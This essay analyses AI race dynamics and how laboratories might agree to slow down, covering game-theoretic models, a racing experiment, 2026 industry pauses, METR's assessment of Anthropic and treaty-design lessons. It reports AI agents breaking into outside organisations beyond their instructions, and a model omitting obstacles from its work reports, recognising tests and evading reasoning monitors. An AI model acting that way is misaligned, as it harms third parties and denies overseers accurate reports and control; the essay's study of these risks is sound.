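*Racing to the Precipice* seems to suggest that laboratories should keep their progress secret, while both papers by Fudenberg and Koh mostly favour openness. Differences in what the firms learn and what they can do about it explain much of the disagreement.

In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, then use that information to make a single choice of precautions. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the model is static, so firms can't observe and respond to each other's choices. A team therefore can't reward a careful rival or punish a careless one. In the models where information helps, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can still slow down or speed up in return, so the prospect of being found out keeps them from racing.

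News of a breakthrough can show both how fast a rival is moving and whether it is keeping to an agreement. Competitors learned from METR's report on Anthropic that the company had become faster, which might lead a close follower to cut corners. If the laboratories had agreed to limit their pace, they would also have learned from the report whether Anthropic was complying. Openness is therefore most likely to do harm when no company is holding back, and to help when all have agreed to. In the trust example, however, faster news about a rival's behaviour can also do harm if firms doubt each other too much.

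This is an inference from separate models. None of them has firms that are unsure of a rival's strength, can observe its behaviour and can respond to both. It is also unclear whether real competitors could read the signals correctly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its capabilities are hard to assess, so two countries may disagree about which is ahead. Each could then believe it is the follower.

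### How much of the excess speed comes from the contest

Even with perfect information, laboratories may race because each wants to be first and because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan calls the second reason the hazard externality and tries to measure it separately from the first.

Gan's model covers three laboratories from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, they get there in 18 months in the model, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the best pace for the three together would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%. Slowing down gives safety researchers time to learn how to control each new level of capability before it arrives.

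Removing the contest would eliminate more than 90% of the difference in risk, even if each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others. The contest's share is smaller if Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger, because that also weakens the contest. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger is three times as responsive to every benefit of speed, including the prize for winning. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the difference, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

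Gan describes these numbers as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research into stronger models. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Impatience and the hazard externality together could explain why a laboratory would refuse to wait for a reduction of up to 0.0075, so Gan set the importance of the contest high enough to account for the rest. If laboratories hurry because they think the danger is small, the model wrongly counts their haste as competition.

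The comparison between policies is more useful than the exact percentages. Making every laboratory devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower the risk only from 75% to 53.6%, because they would still be racing. Restraint by one laboratory also achieves much less than a rule for all of them, since the others slow down only partly, which is a reason to doubt that a company can end a race by setting a good example.

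### An experiment with 338 volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited volunteers online, put them in pairs and asked each person to run a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in each round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied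 by 10%, 60% or 90%.

The prize gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90%. If both always chose Unsafe at that risk, each could expect only about 7 points.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but there was practically no difference. They had also expected general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not. They later added a 10% version and report that its results differed significantly from the other two, but they contradict themselves about the direction. According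 to one caption, people chose Unsafe more often at the higher risks, while the regressions and most of the discussion indicate that they chose it less often.

The more interesting results come from unplanned analyses. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Simpler versions of the analysis gave about 2.3, while the preregistered type of analysis gave 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. People probably did copy their rivals, but the strength of the effect is uncertain. The association may not be entirely causal, because a rival's move also depends on both players' earlier moves.

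The claim in the paper's title has less support. In one version of the analysis, after both players had chosen Safe, being a step further ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance in a version that left out the player's first move. Being ahead did not make players who had just chosen Unsafe more likely to choose Safe. Copying the rival explains people's behaviour better than falling behind does, though falling behind may have led some of them to take risks.

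The experiment also had no shared danger. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and the loser of the race was never at risk. The experiment therefore can't test whether the prospect of a common disaster makes people hold back, as the models predict. Players also saw each other's moves after every round, so nobody could race in secret.

The volunteers tended to copy their rivals' moves, even though matching an Unsafe move could leave both players much worse off. Copying could also encourage restraint, since players were more likely to choose Safe when their rival had just done so. Because the experimenter controls the risk and records every move, such experiments can show whether a pattern appears under known rules. They can't be used to estimate how likely a company is to skip a safety test, because volunteers playing for small sums are in a very different position from a laboratory's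 board, which has lawyers, investors and months to decide.

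## Autumn 2026: news of approaching self-improvement, and what happened to restraint

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who worked in AI signed a letter calling for deliberate pacing. By the end of September, several companies had interrupted their own work or endorsed a slowdown. Between October and mid-November, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave signs that AI was beginning to speed up the development of AI.

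### Pauses that followed accidents

Most of the delays before October followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta's Muse model broke into another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September, after an inquiry by The Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

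OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at reporting to them what it had done.

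Even a company with no competitors would have reason to stop in these cases, since a model that breaks into other people's computers can lead to lawsuits and investigations. The company can also resume as soon as it has fixed the fault. OpenAI and Anthropic lost time to these pauses while others kept working, but the pauses are weak evidence that either company would slow down as part of an agreement with its rivals.

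### Amodei's call for slower progress

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier considered even a substantial slowdown untenable because he expected authoritarian countries to carry on regardless. He changed his position on 12 September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

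Amodei argued that self-improvement was a reason to slow down, because faster progress left less time to learn how to control each new model. People usually expect it to make laboratories hurry, since it would raise the value of a lead. Amodei thought the pause the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

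He wanted each frontier laboratory to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access.

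Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also supported the call. This committed them to little, because an evaluator can report how fast a company is moving but can't slow it down. Limits on the pace would have restricted them much more, and the companies had a legal reason not to agree on any by themselves. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

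On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not address how fast the companies develop AI, so Trump could sign it while still rejecting a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. He also welcomed a new channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other.

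### What METR examined at Anthropic

In October, Sergey Brin made a vague remark about self-improvement at Google, which Google DeepMind's report did not support. Anthropic's news was more specific. On 2 November it told investors that it might soon meet its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and three days later METR published its assessment.

Anthropic had attached promises to that threshold. According to Rodriguez, it planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development by the time it reached the threshold. It invited METR to examine its August claim that it had not yet reached that point.

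METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to Lorica, its researchers studied test scores for released and unreleased models, the computing power used in training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR receives donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

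The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. This was higher than the 1.7 times that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Taking other evidence and doubts into account, METR concluded that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

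METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. If the extra speed divides in that proportion, Anthropic would be moving only about 1.2 times as fast as before if it had no help from AI. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted.

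Employees mostly used AI as an assistant and did not hand whole projects over to it, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

### Doubts about the estimate

METR itself warned that an index built on easily checked tasks may exaggerate how much the models have improved at real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more of the research.

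Whether the acceleration will continue is harder to judge. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months from algorithms, computing power or data. But its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. The full report would therefore not settle every question.

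Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said they protected commercially sensitive information as well as keeping others from speeding up. Both reasons are plausible but hard to separate, because a method that would help a rival catch up is valuable to Anthropic for that reason. Mowshowitz thought Congress should subpoena the full report.

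METR also compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from Anthropic's policy and METR's findings that the company had already crossed its threshold.

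According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the second of its three unreleased models in August or September and the third in September or October. So it completed at least one of its strongest models at about the time Amodei called for slower progress. In October, METR still put the company's pace at about twice the earlier rate. There was no visible sign of a change in policy, though a few weeks may be too short for one to show up in test scores.

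### New models from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, twelve days after METR's report and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented it as a model for the hardest projects. OpenAI charged developers 20% less for it than for GPT-6 Astra, and claimed that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

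OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, meaning that the model could contribute substantially to improving AI systems. It was the first model with that rating that OpenAI had offered to the public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before OpenAI's staff used the model more widely for programming, the company evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research systems better, and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them.

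OpenAI's own tests also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of reports on its work, and that it showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it. Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He did not expect OpenAI's monitoring to be enough when it mattered most. These faults are more serious in a model that helps to build its successors, because its developers rely on its reports to know what it has changed.

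The release combined racing with caution. In a test using recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser, the new model ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI went ahead with the launch but responded to the result by restricting the public version so strictly that it was less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cybersecurity work.

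There is no evidence that METR's report hurried GPT-6.2. OpenAI must have trained the model before the report came out, and it needed a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra whatever Anthropic did. Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon even earlier, on 30 September, one day after the accord, and limited access to it at first.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company would use the time to better protect its models' weights and to improve alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend). According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, many from the teams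 that make its models more capable.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Anthropic said it would wait longer if its safeguards were still not good enough in January. It also began testing a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period it may use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make the next generation more capable.

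Amodei asked for a law requiring a much longer waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, along with risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wanted regulators to have the power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He argued that voluntary rules were insufficient because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he described Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. OpenAI responded with its own proposals about two weeks after GPT-6.2 went on sale.

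The delay is the clearest case of a frontier laboratory slowing down without an accident to explain it, but it was small. Even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks, its pace over a full year would have fallen from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.7. The delay did not stop all progress, and most of the company's chips could keep working. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimated that pretraining's share of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic would fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while post-training would use 55%. But a new generation of models still has to begin with pretraining, so the delay probably postpones the next large improvement.

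The delay may also have been less voluntary than it sounds. Anthropic had planned to finish this kind of work before it reached the threshold it was now warning investors about, so it had to hurry to follow its own policy. It had also already raised $81 billion when it announced the delay, eleven days after its stock market debut. Even so, a company that cared only about its lead could have rewritten the policy and begun training on time.

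| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,100 people who work in AI call for pacing | Words |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause parts of their training | Action, after accidents |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower progress and several rivals agree | Words, with a promise to admit evaluators |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training and holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Action, because models exceeded their instructions |
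| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Words |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | Tighter limits on use, but no delay |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it has postponed pretraining | Action, with no accident named |

The news about self-improvement did not end what little restraint there was. The company that slowed down was the one whose progress had caused the most alarm, so its delay doesn't show how a follower behaves. OpenAI and Google were followers, and they kept releasing models. No agreement bound them to a particular pace, so their conduct doesn't show whether they would have broken one.

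Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the delay. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a successful company's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leader and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that the safety practices at the "top" are still woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but thinks the effect is weaker.

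### Whether China rules out a slowdown

Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In his September essay he argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. A seven-month lead, for example, would be gone after fourteen months if the Americans worked at half speed and the Chinese kept their pace.

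A slowdown gives up less of the American lead if American companies have just sped up. Halving Anthropic's pace in October would have returned it to about its earlier rate, at which Chinese developers had stayed an average of seven months behind the American frontier. The lead would then have shrunk little or not at all, unless Chinese laboratories had also begun to automate their research.

Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible to leave more room to slow down. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. In his second essay, Amodei therefore asked for limits on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres. By December, the Commerce Department had issued new rules that also limited remote access.

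Qian replied that no lead will ever feel large enough. The proposals for widening the lead include accelerating American AI, even through recursive self-improvement, so that it can slow down later. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development.

She also examined the advantages that are supposed to let China catch up. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the surplus into better AI without more advanced chips. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so laboratories in both countries train their models on largely the same material. These are good reasons to doubt that China would surge ahead during a short slowdown, but they don't establish how long a slowdown could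 safely last.

ChinaTalk, the newsletter that published Qian's essay, tried to estimate this in another article. It started from the Institute for Progress's finding that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past experience, that advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is six or seven months, so Chinese laboratories seem to make up about half of the expected lead by learning from American models. ChinaTalk compares this to cycling, where a rider close behind the leader faces less wind.

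Distillation is the best-known way for Chinese laboratories to follow American ones, but they can also buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price, or concentrate on methods that others have shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to follow. ChinaTalk therefore expects that restricting American laboratories' computing power, or their use of AI for research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If so, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

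A rough calculation shows why the loss may be moderate. The American computing advantage of 16 times is four doublings. If each doubling accounts for an equal share of the 13-month underlying lead, it is worth a little over three months. American laboratories could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months of that lead. The same arithmetic suggests that the new chip rules would add little to the lead. Remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's computing power for AI. If Chinese laboratories lost all remote access, the American advantage would rise from 16 times to about 21 times, which is worth little more than a month.

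The benefit of following is the least well-supported number in this chain. The evidence for it is scarce, and some comes from DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's answers. The benefit may also be changing. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99%, though it expects some to find a way around this. But when a model writes software, its actions remain visible, and a follower can learn from them and check the resulting code with tests. Programming is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

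American laboratories could instead keep training at full speed and hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk thinks this would preserve their lead, or even widen it, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But it would not address the danger that worried Amodei in September, since Anthropic's unreleased models were the ones speeding up its research.

Competition with China also explains less of what happened in 2026 than the debate suggests. Anthropic's six-week delay used up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, so the limit Amodei described would have allowed a considerably longer delay. OpenAI was a much closer competitor. It cut its prices and compared its new model with Anthropic's in the same month that Anthropic postponed training its next model.

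## Designing agreements that survive news of a rival's breakthrough

No agreement bound OpenAI or Google when they kept releasing models in November 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already written down what they would do if a rival pulled ahead. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear treaties since the 1960s.

### Company promises about rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for safety precautions. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a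 better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI could easily avoid keeping this promise, because it decides for itself which rivals are value-aligned and how likely they are to succeed. It may also have dropped the promise. The new list of principles that Altman (2026) published in April, *Our principles*, doesn't mention stepping aside, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, although the charter containing the promise stayed on OpenAI's website. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. So under the new principles, a shared safety problem could still lead OpenAI to cooperate, but a rival's lead alone would not.

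OpenAI's policy for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, addresses careless rivals. If another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements", according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. A company that followed these conditions could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful developer.

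The trigger is a release, so news that a rival was privately using a self-improving model would not be enough. However, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's own leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, with oversight from a board committee. Those leaders would also have a reason to want an adjustment, because safeguards are expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI was still applying the framework in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, but it had been rewriting the whole document that August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and the new version may not keep the condition about rivals.

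Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Since version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026, that commitment has applied only when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. News that a rival had caught up would therefore cancel the commitment, even if the rival was careful or the news later turned out to be false. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop stronger ones does not depend on having a lead.

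| Promise | If a careful rival pulls ahead | If a careless rival pulls ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival | OpenAI has promised nothing |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI keeps its safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards after the rival releases a high-risk system |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 | The promise to pause lapses | The promise to pause lapses |
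| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The wait continues | The wait continues, though Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it |

Anthropic also said in 2026 that it would slow down if every other leading developer verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse.

### Withdrawal from nuclear treaties

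The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. A country could withdraw with three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, sets the same condition and notice period, but a country that leaves must also explain the events to the United Nations Security Council. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, would require six months' notice.

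Each country judges its own supreme interests, so these conditions can't stop a determined government from leaving. But the 1963 treaty survived a rival's breakthrough. China, which had refused to sign it, exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union withdrew. American negotiators had wanted the right to withdraw partly because they expected a Chinese test. Two weeks before the explosion, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the public that a test might be coming. The United States and the Soviet Union were still far ahead of China and could keep testing underground, so they had little to gain from leaving.

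Notice periods can also give governments time to change their minds. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then held talks with the United States and suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced again that it was leaving, and claimed that only one day of its original notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

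A notice period protects the other parties only if nothing decisive can happen before it ends. The Soviet Union secretly prepared its 1961 nuclear tests while still observing the testing moratorium, and an AI company could likewise gather chips and data for a large training run while still complying with an agreement. Three months is also a much larger share of a typical lead in AI than it was of a lead in nuclear weapons.

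### Why an escape clause should cost something

An escape clause lets a party suspend its obligations under stated conditions without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained in 2001 why trade agreements have them. Governments can't foresee every shock, such as a surge in imports that threatens a politically important industry. If an agreement makes no allowance for them, a government under enough pressure will break it.

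Suppose continued cooperation is worth 10 to a country, and breaking the agreement would gain it 2 in normal times but 12 after a shock. With no escape clause, the country breaks the agreement after a shock, because 12 is more than 10, and cooperation ends. Now suppose the country can temporarily suspend its obligations for a fee of 5. In normal times it complies, because the fee is more than the gain of 2. After a shock it pays the fee, keeps a net gain of 7, and still has the 10 from future cooperation.

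The fee for using the escape clause has to be more than 2, or the country will use the clause all the time, and less than 10, or it will prefer to leave the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner also found that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, since governments are less afraid of being trapped.

In an agreement on AI, a laboratory that wanted to speed up might have to give computing time to safety research, admit more inspectors or forfeit a deposit. These requirements work only while the laboratory still values the agreement. If it believes that a lead in self-improving AI will be permanent, it may see little value in cooperating afterwards and leave without meeting any of them. Anthropic's six-week delay has the opposite weakness, as Tech Trenches noted, because Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume and faces no penalty for resuming.

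### How much to believe one report

Suppose a report says that a rival has crossed an agreed line, for example by letting AI develop its own successor without human involvement. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 similar cases, 5% of the rivals have crossed the line. Reports correctly flag 90% of these rivals but wrongly flag 10% of the others.

| | Had crossed the line | Had not | Chance that a rival in this group had crossed |
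|---|---|---|---|
| All rivals | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Flagged by one report | 90 | 190 | 32% |
| Flagged by two independent reports | 81 | 19 | 81% |

If reports are right nine times out of ten, about two-thirds of the rivals they flag are still innocent, because innocent rivals are so much more common than guilty ones. A second report that agrees raises the probability of guilt to 81%. If the second report finds nothing, the probability returns to its original 5%, so checking can calm people as well as alarm them.

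The second report must be independent. If half of all second reports repeat the first, two reports together raise the probability to only 45%. News about a secretive company often has this problem. Anthropic's warning to investors, its employees' estimates of their productivity and METR's assessment all relied heavily on Anthropic's data, so together they were weaker evidence than three independent sources would have been. In 1949, by contrast, American scientists collected new dust samples before concluding that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

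Requiring a second report also means missing more true crossings, 19 of the 100 instead of 10. Whether to wait depends on which mistake is worse. After one report, when the chance of a true crossing is 32%, a full response makes sense only if ignoring a true crossing would do more than about twice as much harm as reacting to a false one. After two reports, when the chance is 81%, it makes sense even if ignoring a true crossing would do only a quarter as much harm.

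Someone who thinks ignoring a true crossing would be 20 times worse than responding to a false alarm would respond before receiving any report, since a 5% chance is enough. Truman reasoned roughly this way about the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Better monitoring can't reassure people with this view unless it brings the probability well below 5%, or the agreement makes a rival's lead less dangerous to them.

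The result also depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of rivals have crossed the line. If 20% had, one report would raise the probability to 69%. A company that announces it is close to self-improvement therefore makes later reports that it has crossed the line more believable.

### Cooperation when false alarms are certain

An agreement that lasts for years will have false alarms, so its members need a way to respond to them without ending the agreement. In 1984, Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of companies that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each company sees only the market price, so when the price falls, it can't tell whether another member is secretly producing more or demand is weak.

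In their model, whenever the price falls below a set level, all the companies compete for a fixed period and then start cooperating again. This makes cheating unprofitable, so nobody cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The companies know this but have to go through with each price war, because otherwise a company could cheat without being punished.

A simple version shows how much it helps to have better evidence. Suppose two laboratories each earn 3 a month while both hold back and 1 while both race. A laboratory that secretly cheats earns an extra 2 that month. A report on whether either has cheated comes out every month, with the same error rates as before. If both race for one month after a bad report, a laboratory still gains by cheating. If they race for two months, it doesn't, but false alarms then cause honest laboratories to spend a sixth of their time racing.

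If the laboratories act only on two independent reports, two months of racing is still enough to prevent cheating, and they spend only 2% of their time racing because of false alarms. If one bad report instead ended the agreement permanently, two honest laboratories could expect it to last about ten months.

But a price war costs companies only money, while a month of racing in AI might expose everyone to a disaster or give one laboratory a lead that the others can't reverse. An agreement on AI would therefore need penalties other than racing, at least as the first response to a report.

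### Agreed measurements

Laboratories need to agree in advance on what counts as exceeding a limit, or they will argue about it when news of a breakthrough arrives. A few hours after Amodei published his essay of 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how much smarter than people an AI may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Before moving to a higher level of ability, a company would have to prove it had protected itself against the risks of that level, and the limit would rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

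OpenAI wants to measure ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the text has N tokens and the model gave each one that actually came next a probability of p, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that always gives four possible next tokens equal probability has a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. One likely reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. If one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, another that predicts the whole text equally well but divides it into 1,500 tokens has a perplexity of 4.

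Laboratories could fix this by calculating the score per character on the same text. Progress from post-training and from letting models reason for longer is harder to deal with, because it may barely change perplexity. A company could also stay under the limit by training a model to predict ordinary text badly. Perplexity doesn't measure how much AI is speeding up research either, and METR's estimates of that speedup for Anthropic varied too widely to serve as a trigger.

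If the news is true, an agreed measurement saves the members time because they don't have to argue about what the news means, but it gives them no power over the rival.

### Joint fact-finding before any response

Members could agree not to respond to a reported breakthrough until a joint team has examined it. The evaluators that Amodei wants inside each company could do much of this work. He calls placing them there the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

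Mowshowitz writes that the laboratories let evaluators in but stopped short of full employee-like access, partly to protect the laboratories' intellectual property. An investigation of a rival's breakthrough would have to examine the methods that the rival most wants to hide. Mowshowitz also worries that a company could manipulate its written risk reports. He says Anthropic already writes one document to satisfy California's AI law and another that reflects how the company really works.

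A laboratory could make its promises more credible by including them in documents where lying carries legal risk, such as filings to investors. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date for its next training run, so nobody could confirm the six-week delay. But Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had recently postponed the work by more than a month. Because a company risks legal trouble if it lies in such a filing, even Tech Trenches believed that Anthropic had delayed something.

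The best objection to joint fact-finding is that it takes too long. METR worked at Anthropic for 78 days and published its report a week later, even though Anthropic had invited it. In the 18-month race that Gan models, AI takes about 15 months to get halfway to surpassing all human scientists, but only about 3 more to go the rest of the way. An investigation as long as METR's that began at the halfway point would finish when it was almost too late to prevent that. Members could shorten the investigation by having evaluators in place before any alarm is raised.

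If the news is true and the rival belongs to the agreement, the investigation gives the members a common basis for acting. If the rival is a Chinese company that won't admit investigators, the members have to rely on intelligence reports, as the United States did during the missile gap.

### Proportionate responses

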